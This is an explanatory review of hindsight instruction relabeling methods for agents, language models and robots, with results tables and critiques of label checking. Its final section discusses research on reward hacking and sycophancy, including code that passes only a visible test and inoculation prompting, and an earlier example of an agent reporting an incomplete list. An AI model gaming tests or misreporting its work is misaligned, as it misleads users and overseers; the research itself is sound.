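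Few settings outside a simulator offer such a teacher. HIGhER therefore trains its own instruction writer, a network that takes the final state of an attempt and outputs a sentence. When the agent succeeds, the program adds the final state and the commanded instruction to the writer's training data. When the agent picks up the wrong object, the writer generates a new instruction, and the program stores a copy of the attempt relabeled with it. Better labels lead to more successes, which in turn provide the data to improve the labels.

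Cideron and colleagues tested HIGhER in a grid world with instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The instruction generator began relabeling after 1,000 successes, when only about a fifth of its sentences were correct, and its accuracy eventually rose to 78%. Q-learning alone did barely better than random behavior. With HIGhER, the agent did nearly as well as one trained with relabeling that was always correct.

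Another of their tests helps explain why an inaccurate writer was good enough. They corrupted each of the four attributes in the perfect teacher's instructions (size, shade, color and type) with a fixed probability. At 50%, only one instruction in sixteen is entirely correct, yet the agent performed 80% as well as it did with perfect labels. In this world, 1.7 attributes are enough on average to pick out the right object, so a half-correct instruction often still identifies it. The errors were also random, and a writer that always confused "put the mug on the shelf" with "put the mug under the shelf" would probably do more harm.

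HIGhER can't generate negative instructions, such as "Do not pick the red ball", or instructions that offer a choice. Unlike hindsight experience replay (HER), it also needs some successes before it can start relabeling. But its labels resemble the instructions the designers gave.

### Relabeling a language model's answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied the idea to language models. In their version of Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), the goal is the instruction, the state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds a *token*, a word or piece of a word. Training alternates between collecting answers and learning from them:

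1. The model answers random training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A fairly high setting for randomness keeps the answers varied.
2. A script compares each final answer with the correct one. If they match, the instruction stays. If they don't, the script changes it to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
3. The model trains by supervised learning to produce each answer from its question and its current instruction.

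One question lists nine objects, including a plum, a flute and a violin, and asks how many are fruits. The correct answer is 6. If the model answers 5, the script changes the recorded instruction to one requesting a wrong answer, so that the response follows it. In tests, the model receives only the instruction to answer correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also relabel partial answers. The program picks a random position in an answer, gives the model everything before it, and trains the model to produce the rest. Their script checks only the final answer, so every remainder gets the same instruction as the whole answer, and the method only adds more starting points for training. In principle, each remainder could get its own instruction, depending on how well the answer continues from there.

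The training loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*_supervised + α · *L*_contrastive + β · *L*_entropy

The supervised part is ordinary cloning. The contrastive part compares the examples in a batch. Let *P*ᵢₖ be the log-probability of answer *i* given the question and instruction of example *k*. Then

*L*_contrastive = −Σᵢ log [ exp(*P*ᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*P*ᵢₖ) ]

This loss is small when each answer is much more likely under its own question and instruction than under the others. Zhang and colleagues added it to stop the model from giving the same output whatever the instruction. But most of the other examples in a random batch also have a different question, so it rarely compares the "correct" and "wrong" instructions for the same question. The entropy term penalizes the model for becoming too certain too early, which would leave little variety in the next round of sampling. The weights α and β were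 1 and 0.001.

They tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models, using FLAN-T5-large, a model that is small by current standards. One alternative was PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Another was filtered imitation, which discards the wrong answers and clones the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers, served as a reference. These are some of the success rates, in percent, with averages calculated from all 12 tasks:

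| Task | Untrained | PPO | Filtered imitation | HIR | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking five swapped objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Recognizing geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Sorting words | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
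| Average of all 12 tasks | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

HIR's average is about 11 points above filtered imitation and 33 above PPO. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same margins, but their sentence names PPO first, so readers can easily match the margins to the wrong methods.

About three quarters of the advantage over filtered imitation comes from the first three tasks in the table. The tracking results are hard to explain. Fine-tuning used the correct answer to every training question, more information than HIR received, and still did no better than guessing, so the feedback in HIR's wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. With a smaller model, HIR scored 36.8% with five objects but 68.3% with seven, which is harder. This suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run.

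HIR was also sensitive to its settings. On a logic task with three objects, it scored 91.7%, compared with 75.0% without partial answers and 48.3% without the entropy term. Without label smoothing, a standard technique that discourages overconfident predictions, it scored 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues report no test without the contrastive term.

### Is "correct" a goal?

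"Generate a wrong answer to this problem" is a true label for a wrong answer, but it carries much less information than HER's labels. When HER relabels a failed attempt to put a mug on a shelf, the new goal specifies where the mug ended up. HIR's approach would label every miss "put the mug anywhere but on the shelf". A robot trained this way could not learn from those attempts how to reach a particular place, because the table, the floor and the sink would all have the same label.

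A right-or-wrong label is closer to a reward written in words. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) study models that learn to produce answers from a question and the feedback each answer received, in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. When asked for an answer that would earn particular feedback, such a model reweights its old answers by how likely each is to earn it, as in Russo's analysis of copying successes. Luo and colleagues prove that when the only feedback is right or wrong, requesting "right" gives a policy that maximizes a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

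Suppose a model answers the fruit question with 6 in 40% of its attempts, 5 in 45% and 7 in 15%. After relabeling, every example labeled "correct" has the answer 6, while three quarters of the "wrong" examples have 5 and the rest have 7. A model that matched this data exactly would always answer 6 when asked for a correct answer, and so would a model trained by filtered imitation. In theory, then, the wrong answers affect only how the model responds when asked for a wrong answer. They can improve its correct answers only through the extra loss terms or because a single network shares what it learns between the two instructions. Failures help more directly in HER, because learning to reach one place teaches the agent part of the route to another.

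Zhang and colleagues suggest that a scoring model could supply finer labels, such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". Asking for such an answer resembles asking Decision Transformer for a certain return, and luck causes the same problem. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time, and HIR will store those guesses as examples of how to answer correctly.

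Luo and colleagues use feedback in ordinary language, which gives more detail about an answer than a score does. They note that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both score 0.8. Their model trains on all such comments, and a user then asks for an answer that would earn a good comment. In early experiments, the method matched or outperformed methods that use numerical rewards. Unlike HER's labels, which identify what an attempt reached, these comments judge the answer.

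For some questions, relabeling can work as it does in HER. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the target in the prompt to match the model's result. If the target was 24 and the model's steps made 20, the relabeled prompt would have 20 as its target, and the steps would be a valid solution. This works because the target is a number that a program can replace. The fruit question has no such target, so a relabeler would have to remove a fruit from the list to make 5 correct.

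### Listing everything an agent achieved

Language models now also control agents that click links or open cupboards and read the results as text. An agent that fails at its assigned task may complete several others while trying. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), in which a second language model lists all the tasks the agent completed.

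One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in text form. The agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It visits the microwave, takes a mug from the coffee machine and puts the mug on the fridge. The relabeler reads the whole record and gives it the goal "put a mug on a fridge". HSL treats each attempt as follows:

1. The relabeler tracks the agent's location and what it is holding after every action, and notes each goal as soon as the agent achieves it. It does this for successful attempts too.
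2. For each goal, the program cuts the record at the step that achieved it. If the agent achieved nothing, the program discards the attempt.
3. The relabeler marks every remaining action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal.
4. The agent trains on the relevant actions, alongside ordinary expert demonstrations.

Unlike goal-conditioned supervised learning, HSL can therefore leave out detours. For an attempt with *T* actions and a new instruction *I*′, the loss is

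*L* = −(1/*T*) · Σₜ *z*ₜ · log π(*a*ₜ | history, *I*′)

where *z*ₜ is 1 for a relevant action and 0 for an irrelevant one. The agent still reads about the visit to the microwave as part of the history, but it doesn't train to repeat that visit. It is harder to judge actions that were sensible at the time but turned out to be useless. If the agent didn't know where the mug was, looking in an empty cupboard may have been a good idea. The relabeler's instructions allow for early exploration of this kind, without a firm rule about how much of it counts as relevant.

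HSL also chooses some examples more often than others, because easy goals would otherwise dominate the data. An attempt with *n* relevant actions out of *T* gets the weight

*w* = (*n* / *T*)^α · *n*

The fraction measures how direct the attempt was, and *n* stands in for the difficulty of the goal. With α at 0.8, as in the experiments, two attempts might compare like this:

| Relabeled goal | Actions | Relevant actions | Weight |
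|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mug on the fridge | 5 | 4 | 0.8^0.8 × 4 = 3.3 |
| Put a clean plate in the cabinet | 20 | 10 | 0.5^0.8 × 10 = 5.7 |

The agent would train on the plate about 1.7 times as often as on the mug, even though half of its actions with the plate were useless. If the plate had taken 40 actions instead of 20, its weight would also be 3.3. Neither factor depends on how much anyone wants the goal achieved.

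**The theorem.** Li and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the agent and the best policy, measured by how differently they choose actions in the situations the agent meets:

gap ≤ *D*_expert + *C* · κ · √(½ · *D*_relabeled) + *C* · δ

Each *D* measures how poorly the agent fits one kind of data. The coverage ratio κ is large when the best policy often visits situations that are rare in the relabeled data, and δ is the difference between the relabeled behavior and the best behavior. *C* is 2(*T* − 1), where *T* is now the maximum length of an attempt. Training on relabeled data therefore lowers the bound, and it helps more when the data covers the situations the best policy visits and contains few bad actions. The weights are meant to reduce κ, and the masking is meant to reduce δ.

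The bound is useful for guiding design but offers little guarantee. ALFWorld allows 40 actions, so *C* is 78, and if δ is above 0.013, the last term alone exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible gap. The final step of the proof also drops a constant of 1/4.

**Results.** The agent was a language model with 1 billion parameters and the relabeler was one with 70 billion. PlanCraft tests crafting in the video game Minecraft, and WebShop tests shopping on a simulated website. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer some responses over others, in this case expert demonstrations over the agent's own failures. The results are success rates in percent, except for WebShop, where they are scores out of 100:

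| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 82.1 | 78.4 | 70.0 | 63.8 |
| Expert demonstrations and HSL | 93.6 | 97.8 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| DPO | 85.7 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 69.5 |
| DPO and HSL | 92.9 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 70.5 |

The gains are large in ALFWorld, where an agent can achieve many things by accident, and small in WebShop, where each attempt ends with one purchase. In ALFWorld's new rooms, DPO with HSL reached 92.5% with 800 demonstrations, while DPO alone reached 82.8% with more than 3,200. The ALFWorld gains were consistent across three training runs.

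When the large model controlled the agent itself, it completed only 34% of tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones, so its own skill at the tasks doesn't explain the gains. But 90% of its labels were correct in a sample that Li and colleagues checked by hand. Recognizing what an agent has done is easier than deciding what it should do next. Relabeling took up nearly two thirds of the computing time in each training step.

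Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are success rates in ALFWorld's new rooms, in percent, by number of expert demonstrations:

| Version | 800 | 1,600 | More than 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HSL | 83.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 |
| Equal weights | 80.0 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| No masking | 58.2 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| Only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| No relabeling | 55.2 | 64.2 | 78.4 |

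Masking helped most with the fewest demonstrations, when the agent wandered a lot. Without masking, relabeling hardly helped. The version that relabels only the final goal of failed attempts is closest to earlier methods, and with the full set of demonstrations it did worse than no relabeling. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent fails less often, which leaves less data to relabel. This explains why the version stopped improving, but not why it did worse than no relabeling. Perhaps the few remaining failures were unrepresentative but still made up a fixed share of the training.

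HSL can only teach what agents happen to do. With 800 demonstrations, the most common relabeled goal was putting an object somewhere, and the agent succeeded at this every time. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled data because agents rarely did it by chance, and the success rate on that task was 55%.

The relabeler in ALFWorld also had a list of six allowed types of goal, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, so every label was something the designers might have requested. *AgentHER* describes a relabeler that writes freely but has to produce a plausible user request. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks treat all goals as equally valuable and safe, and that outside those benchmarks, goals an agent achieves by accident may be worthless or malicious. They propose comparing each new goal with the user's instruction and filtering out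 harmful ones.

### Describing the route as well as the end

Some instructions specify a route, such as "walk past the mirror, turn right and stop at the kitchen counter." If a robot reaches the counter another way, the label "go to the kitchen counter" is true but leaves out the route. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) relabel the whole route instead.

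Their method, Φ-Nav, works with simulated robots that navigate buildings by camera. During an attempt, the robot sometimes follows an expert's actions and sometimes its own, and it trains on the expert's choice at every step. Afterward, a model that can interpret video writes an instruction for the route the robot actually took. Its prompt includes one expert route with a human-written instruction, so that the new instruction has a similar style. The robot then trains to repeat its own actions in response to the new instruction. The total loss is

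*L* = *L*_expert + λ · *L*_hindsight

The weight λ depends on how well the new instruction matches the video. Kim and colleagues calculate it with CLIP, a network that measures how similar an image is to a piece of text. Half of the score comes from comparing the instruction with the average of all the video frames, and the other half comes from comparing the landmarks it mentions with individual frames. A vague instruction for a featureless corridor therefore has less influence than one that correctly mentions a large mirror.

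On a benchmark with instructions of about 32 words, Φ-Nav raised an existing navigation system's success rate in new buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 1 gave success rates of only 59.1% and 58.6%. On a benchmark with instructions of about 120 words, the success rate improved by about one point, probably because long routes are harder to describe accurately. The measure of how closely the robot followed the expert's route also improved by only about one point.

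The score λ ignores the order of the video's frames, which matters for routes, because it averages the frames and matches each landmark with whichever frame fits best. Playing the video backward would leave λ unchanged, so an instruction that lists the right landmarks in the wrong order gets no penalty.

A detour is a mistake only if the instruction leaves it out. If the robot walks to the mirror, turns around and goes to the counter, but the instruction mentions only the counter, then cloning teaches the robot to repeat the unnecessary walk to the mirror. Adding the mirror to the instruction makes the same movements correct, and the robot learns to take that route only when the instruction describes it, though few people would ask for such a route.

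## How can a new instruction be checked against what happened?

If a robot puts a roll of tape in a bowl and the relabeler writes "put the mug in the bowl", the robot learns to reach for tape when a user wants a mug. Outside a simulator, the only record of what happened is often a video or a log of web pages, so researchers use additional models to check the label against it.

### Ways to get a label wrong

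A relabeler can produce an instruction that describes something the robot didn't do. Xu and colleagues show an attempt in which a robot was supposed to put a wine bottle in a bowl. Their relabeler described the attempt as pouring the bottle's contents into the bowl. A policy trained on many such labels would associate the word "pour" with carrying a bottle.

A new instruction can also name the wrong object. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) lists the ten labels that its system ranked highest for a recording of a robot arm placing a green can in a white bowl. One label mentions a blue can, another a silver can and another a Red Bull can.

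Relabeling can make an accident look intentional. Suppose a robot arm's elbow nudges a mug to the left while its gripper is reaching for something else. The instruction "push the mug to the left" matches the outcome, but the arm's movements are a poor way to push a mug.

Finally, a label can be true but too vague to guide action. "Move an object" fits almost every attempt in which the arm touches something, so a policy can't learn from it which object to move or where. Xu and colleagues identify overly generic instructions as a source of noise in their method. Their relabeler has to use short names such as "bowl", which would be ambiguous in a kitchen with two bowls.

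A check for truth can catch inventions and wrong objects. Accidents and vague labels may pass it.

### How AgentHER checks a label

*AgentHER* relabels the failed runs of agents that use websites or call online services. It processes each run as follows:

1. **Classify the failure.** A set of rules or a model decides what went wrong, for example that the agent stopped early, broke one of the user's conditions or ran into a faulty tool. It also gives the run a weight between 0 and 1. The program discards runs that contain nothing useful and those with a weight below 0.3, such as runs in which the agent made up what it had seen.
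2. **Extract the outcomes.** A model lists what the agent achieved, whatever the original goal was. It may include only facts that appear in the run's observations.
3. **Write a new prompt.** GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a request that the run would satisfy perfectly and rates its own confidence. It sees the original request only as a guide to style.
4. **Verify it.** Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer, reads the new request and the whole run. It has to reject the request if the observations leave any claim unsupported.

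The program accepts the label if both models' confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise it tries again, up to three attempts in all. If every attempt fails, a loophole in the published algorithm still lets the program accept a label that GPT-4o mini rated slightly below the threshold, without Qwen checking it.

The agent then trains on the accepted pairs. It also learns that the new request matches the run better than the original request does, so the data still shows that the run missed its original goal. Relabeling 3,000 runs cost about $3 and took 26 minutes.

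Three doctoral students rated 200 relabeled runs from each of two benchmarks to measure precision, the share of accepted labels that are valid. They saw the full run and the new request, but not the original request or the models' confidence. They judged whether the run correctly and completely demonstrated the new request, and the majority decided. On WebArena, which tests agents on copies of common kinds of website, 97.1% of the labels that had passed both models were valid. Four of 137 were invalid, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 93% to 99%. On ToolBench, which tests the use of online services, 96.0% were valid.

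These are success rates, in percent, on tasks the agents had not trained on. The alternative to AgentHER here is training only on successful runs.

| Model | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
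| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 24.8 | 58.3 | 69.0 |

The gains are 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench. Some of this improvement does not depend on accurate labels. When the smaller Qwen model trained on failed runs with randomly chosen prompts, it still reached 20.4% on WebArena, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. Perhaps an agent can learn something about operating a website even from a mislabeled run. But accuracy still matters. Setting the confidence threshold to zero raised the share of false labels from 2.9% to 15% and lowered the success rate from 26.5% to 22.3%.

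A simple formula in *AgentHER* relates precision to the benefit of relabeling. If a share *p* of the labels is true, each true label helps by Δ and each false one does at most ε of harm, then

expected gain ≥ *p* · Δ − (1 − *p*) · ε

With *p* at 0.971, the gain stays positive unless a false label does more than 33 times as much harm as a true one does good. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a relabeler that repeats the same mistake.

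### What two judges can miss together

AgentHER uses two judges, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but only Qwen is independent, because GPT-4o mini also wrote the labels. GPT-4o mini on its own passed 169 WebArena labels, ten of which were false according to the students' ratings. Qwen apparently rejected six of those ten, along with 26 true labels.

Checking a new instruction against the run is also easier than judging whether an agent achieved the user's original goal. With no threshold, 85% of the labels were already true, because the relabeler had written them to fit the run. For the harder task, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with expert reviews of 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had an overall precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge called successful had failed. On WebArena runs, GPT-4o mini's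 precision was between 63% and 67%. On part of the same data, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that newer judges built on general-purpose language models had a precision of 77% to 89% but recognized only 35% to 65% of the successes.

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this with a standard formula. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

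*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Stronger models did not solve the problem. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even higher correlation among nine models, including GPT-4o mini. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

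It is less clear how to choose judges that make different errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer share more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one helped much more, with an error correlation of only 0.07. AgentHER pairs a closed model with an open-weight one, but neither is far stronger than the other, so their errors may well be more correlated.

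One example in *AgentHER* appears to contain such a shared error. A user wanted a list of their open issues on a software project, but only those that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent opened a page with 11 open issues, then filtered for those with recent updates and got eight. The other three must have been the ones the user wanted. But the agent reported eight open issues, all recent, and none out of date.

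The relabeler turned this into a request for all of the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidence of 0.86 and 0.91, because all 11 issues had appeared on the page. They seem to have checked the page but overlooked the agent's answer to the user, which left out three of the issues. A model trained on this pair would learn to give an incomplete list when asked for every open issue.

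### Checking a robot's video

Learning from Hindsight (LfH), the method of Xu and colleagues, relabels attempts while a robot is still learning. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same instruction. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the robot learns nothing.

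LfH steps in when a group's average reward is below 0.8:

1. The program picks one failed attempt at random. A model that can interpret video watches it and receives a list of the objects in the scene.
2. The model decides whether the gripper touched anything. It looks for fingers closing around an object, an object moving or a shadow changing. If it finds no contact, it answers "Nothing", and the program doesn't relabel the group.
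3. Otherwise, the model writes one instruction of fewer than 20 words that describes what the robot did.
4. In a separate query, the same model compares every attempt in the group with this instruction. It gives 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it can't tell.
5. The robot trains on the group with the new instruction and scores, as well as with the original ones.

Suppose a robot tries eight times to put a green container in a bowl and fails each time. The new instruction, based on one of these attempts, is "put the tape in the bowl". Two attempts did this and score 1, one is unclear and scores 0.5, and five did not and score 0, so the average is 0.31. The advantages are about 1.6 for the two successes, 0.4 for the unclear attempt and −0.7 for the five failures. The robot therefore learns both what counts as putting the tape in the bowl and what doesn't. The unclear attempt has a mildly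 positive advantage because its score is above the group's average, and it would be neutral only if that average were 0.5.

All the attempts in a group have to share one instruction because an advantage compares an attempt's score with the scores of the others in its group. If each attempt had its own accurate label, every score would be 1 and all the advantages would be zero again. If some labels were harder to satisfy than others, the scores would not be comparable.

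Since the robot chose its actions while following the old instruction, an exact correction would need the product of ratios that Rauber and colleagues used. In LfH's data, the median product was about two trillionths, and a sixth of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Xu and colleagues therefore correct each step on its own:

*r*ₜ = π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *g*′) / π_old(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *g*)

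Here *o*ₜ is what the robot observes at step *t*, *g* is the old instruction and *g*′ is the new one. The median of this ratio was 0.94. The ratio leaves out how changing the instruction would have affected earlier steps, but training with it was stable. Training with the full product did worse than GRPO without relabeling.

Xu and colleagues tested LfH in simulation on different tasks in scenes the robot knew from demonstrations. LfH took 6 rounds of training to reach the level where GRPO plateaued after about 30. On a physical arm, the task was to put the green container in the bowl, and the robot initially never succeeded. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO alone. Each method had only one training run on the arm, so chance may account for some of the difference.

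They also removed the safeguards one at a time on one set of simulated tasks, and each removal slowed learning. Without the object list, the labels matched the scene less well. Without the "Nothing" option, attempts in which the robot touched nothing became examples of success. Without the "unsure" option, the model had to guess when the video was ambiguous. A relabeler about an eighth of the size kept most of the gains.

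Another test showed how much the robot's success depended on pairing each new instruction with the right movements. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups but kept the scores, success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to zero. With the correct pairing, the trained robot no longer reached for mugs when told to close the microwave, although many of its relabeled attempts had involved mugs.

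LfH uses the same model to write an instruction and, in a separate query, to score it. If the model mistakes a container for a cup when it writes, it may make the same mistake when it scores, and then the second query won't catch the error.

### Labeling demonstrations that succeeded

Xiao and colleagues used relabeling to add detail to successful recordings. Their method, DIAL, started with 80,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot by remote control in an office kitchen. The operators followed 551 set commands and discarded failed or unsafe attempts. A recording made for the command "pick apple" might gain the label "pick up the apple on the right side of the table".

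People described 2,800 of the recordings, with two descriptions per recording. The team used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, the network that compares images with text. They then used CLIP to compare the first and last frames of every recording with 18,719 candidate instructions. GPT-3, an early language model, generated about half of the candidates. Its prompt encouraged it to make up details because the team assumed CLIP would filter out any that didn't fit.

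Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of choosing labels. One takes a fixed number of the best matches for each recording. The other takes every label to which CLIP assigns at least a minimum probability, which can leave a recording with no label. People rated the labels of 50 recordings for accuracy, and each policy made about 80 attempts at instructions that were not in its training data:

| Labels chosen | New labels | Accurate | Policy's success |
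|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Best match | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best 3 matches | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Best 10 matches | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

A policy can therefore benefit from labels even when nearly a third of them are false. The two least accurate sets did worse than no relabeling, even though one had ten times as many labels as recordings. Under AgentHER's formula, a break-even point between 62% and 65% would mean that a false label hurts the policy somewhat less than twice as much as a true label helps it. This estimate is very rough because the sets also differ in size, and a 2.5-point difference is only about two attempts.

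Success fell from 42.5% to 30% when GPT-3 rewrote the instructions without any check against the recorded images. But a check that uses only two frames can't show how the robot got from one to the other. If it picked up a glass, nearly dropped it and put it back, the frames would look the same as if the robot had never moved.

### A teacher who is right by definition

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, ask how fast an agent can learn if a teacher describes each of its attempts. In every round, the agent receives an instruction *x* in a situation *s* and responds with *y*, which could be a whole trajectory. The teacher then supplies an instruction that fits the response. The agent never sees a reward, but its performance depends on a hidden one:

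reward = *P*(*x* | *y*, *s*)

This is the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the original instruction. *Regret* is the total reward the agent loses by not always giving the best response.

Their first result is discouraging. If there are *K* possible responses and *T* rounds, then for any learning method there is a world in which the regret has at least about a 9% chance of reaching

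√(*KT*) / 8

In the proof, the teacher describes every response but one as "A" or "B" with equal probability, and uses "A" slightly more often for the remaining one. The agent learns nothing about other responses from the label for one, so it has to try each of them many times. A robot with four possible moves at each of 20 steps has about a trillion responses to try.

Learning becomes practical if similar responses get similar descriptions. Misra and colleagues assume that the teacher's probabilities have the form

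*P*(*x* | *y*, *s*) = *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*, *s*)

where *f* and *g* are lists of *d* numbers, multiplied entry by entry and added up. The agent knows *g*, which describes the response, and has to learn *f*, which describes the instruction. Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates *f* from past labels and favors responses about which it is still uncertain. Its regret grows roughly with √*T* and depends on *d* but not on *K*, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. In two small experiments, LORIL had 12.3% and 4.8% less regret than the next best method.

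In this theory, the teacher's descriptions define what counts as success, so no label can be false. If the teacher always called mugs bowls, the best agent would fetch a mug when asked for a bowl. If the teacher described every attempt as "the robot moved something", every response would earn the same reward, and an agent that had learned nothing would have no regret. The reward can also be low when the agent follows the instruction. An agent told to "take the mug out of the rack" could do so by moving the mug to the table, but most teachers would describe that attempt as putting the mug on the table.

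### True of the record

Each of these checks compares a label with a record of what happened. AgentHER's verifier isn't given the user's original goal, and neither were the students who measured its precision. The goal therefore can't influence their judgment of whether the label is true, but they also can't tell whether the outcome was useful to the user. Xiao and colleagues had less need to check usefulness because every recording showed a person carrying out an assigned command, whereas a failed attempt may not have produced anything the user wanted.

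Judges are also poor at noticing damage that a label leaves out. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether web agents had done anything unnecessary that might have side effects, only about 7% of its warnings were correct. Better judges would help, but only if they were asked about side effects, because "put the mug on the table" still accurately describes an attempt in which the robot broke a vase on the way.

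## What happens when unwanted behavior is relabeled as requested?

Suppose a user asks a language model for a function that sorts lists, and the model writes one that only returns the expected answer for the one test it can see. A relabeler could change the request to "make this test pass by cheating", which accurately describes the attempt but is something almost nobody should want. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling does much the same when it stores a wrong answer under a request for a wrong answer.

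Training on such pairs can increase a model's ability to misbehave on request while its default, meaning what it does under an ordinary prompt, stays the same or improves. Cloning makes the recorded code more probable, so the model might learn to cheat. But it might also learn that cheating belongs with requests for it, and cheat less when nobody asks.

### Marking text as good or bad

Two methods from 2023 kept bad examples in the training data and labeled them as bad. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did this during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the program put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The trained model produces text by starting from the "good" marker. In a small model, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141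 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tried to stop models from revealing personal details and from writing badly formatted code. Of the three goals, code formatting was the only one where discarding low-scoring documents worked better than the markers.

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a bad answer and a good answer to the same question into one training text, each introduced by a word such as "Bad" or "Good". The model can therefore compare the two as it learns to write the good one. Human judges preferred its summaries in 42.3% of comparisons with a model trained with a single quality label per answer. They preferred the other model's summaries in 29.6% and rated the rest as ties.

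Both methods request good text at the time of use, so neither tests what the model does when the prompt doesn't mention quality.

### Requesting the fault during training

In October 2025, two separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* tested this directly (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues). In this method, developers take training examples that contain an unwanted behavior and add an instruction that requests it. They fine-tune the model on these examples, then use it without the instruction.

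Relabeling unwanted behavior as requested resembles hindsight relabeling because it changes the instruction to suit an existing response, but this is only an analogy. A person usually writes one instruction for a known fault and adds it to every example, while a hindsight relabeler infers a goal from each outcome. Wichers and colleagues cite hindsight experience replay in a short list of methods that train a model to act differently under different conditions, but they point out that those methods need labels to separate wanted outputs from unwanted ones, while their own does not.

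They tested four kinds of data:

| Task and model | Fault in the training data | Added instruction | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only on this test | Less cheating, more correct code |
| Rating restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Reviews about ambiance are more positive | Regained most of the accuracy the fault had cost |
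| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | The model always agrees with the user | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, slightly worse at the task |
| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen 2 7B | Insults | Write a mean reply | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive |

In the main Python experiment, every training example showed cheating. Even so, models trained with two of the four instructions wrote more correct programs than before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the models still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using the language C#, worked much less well.

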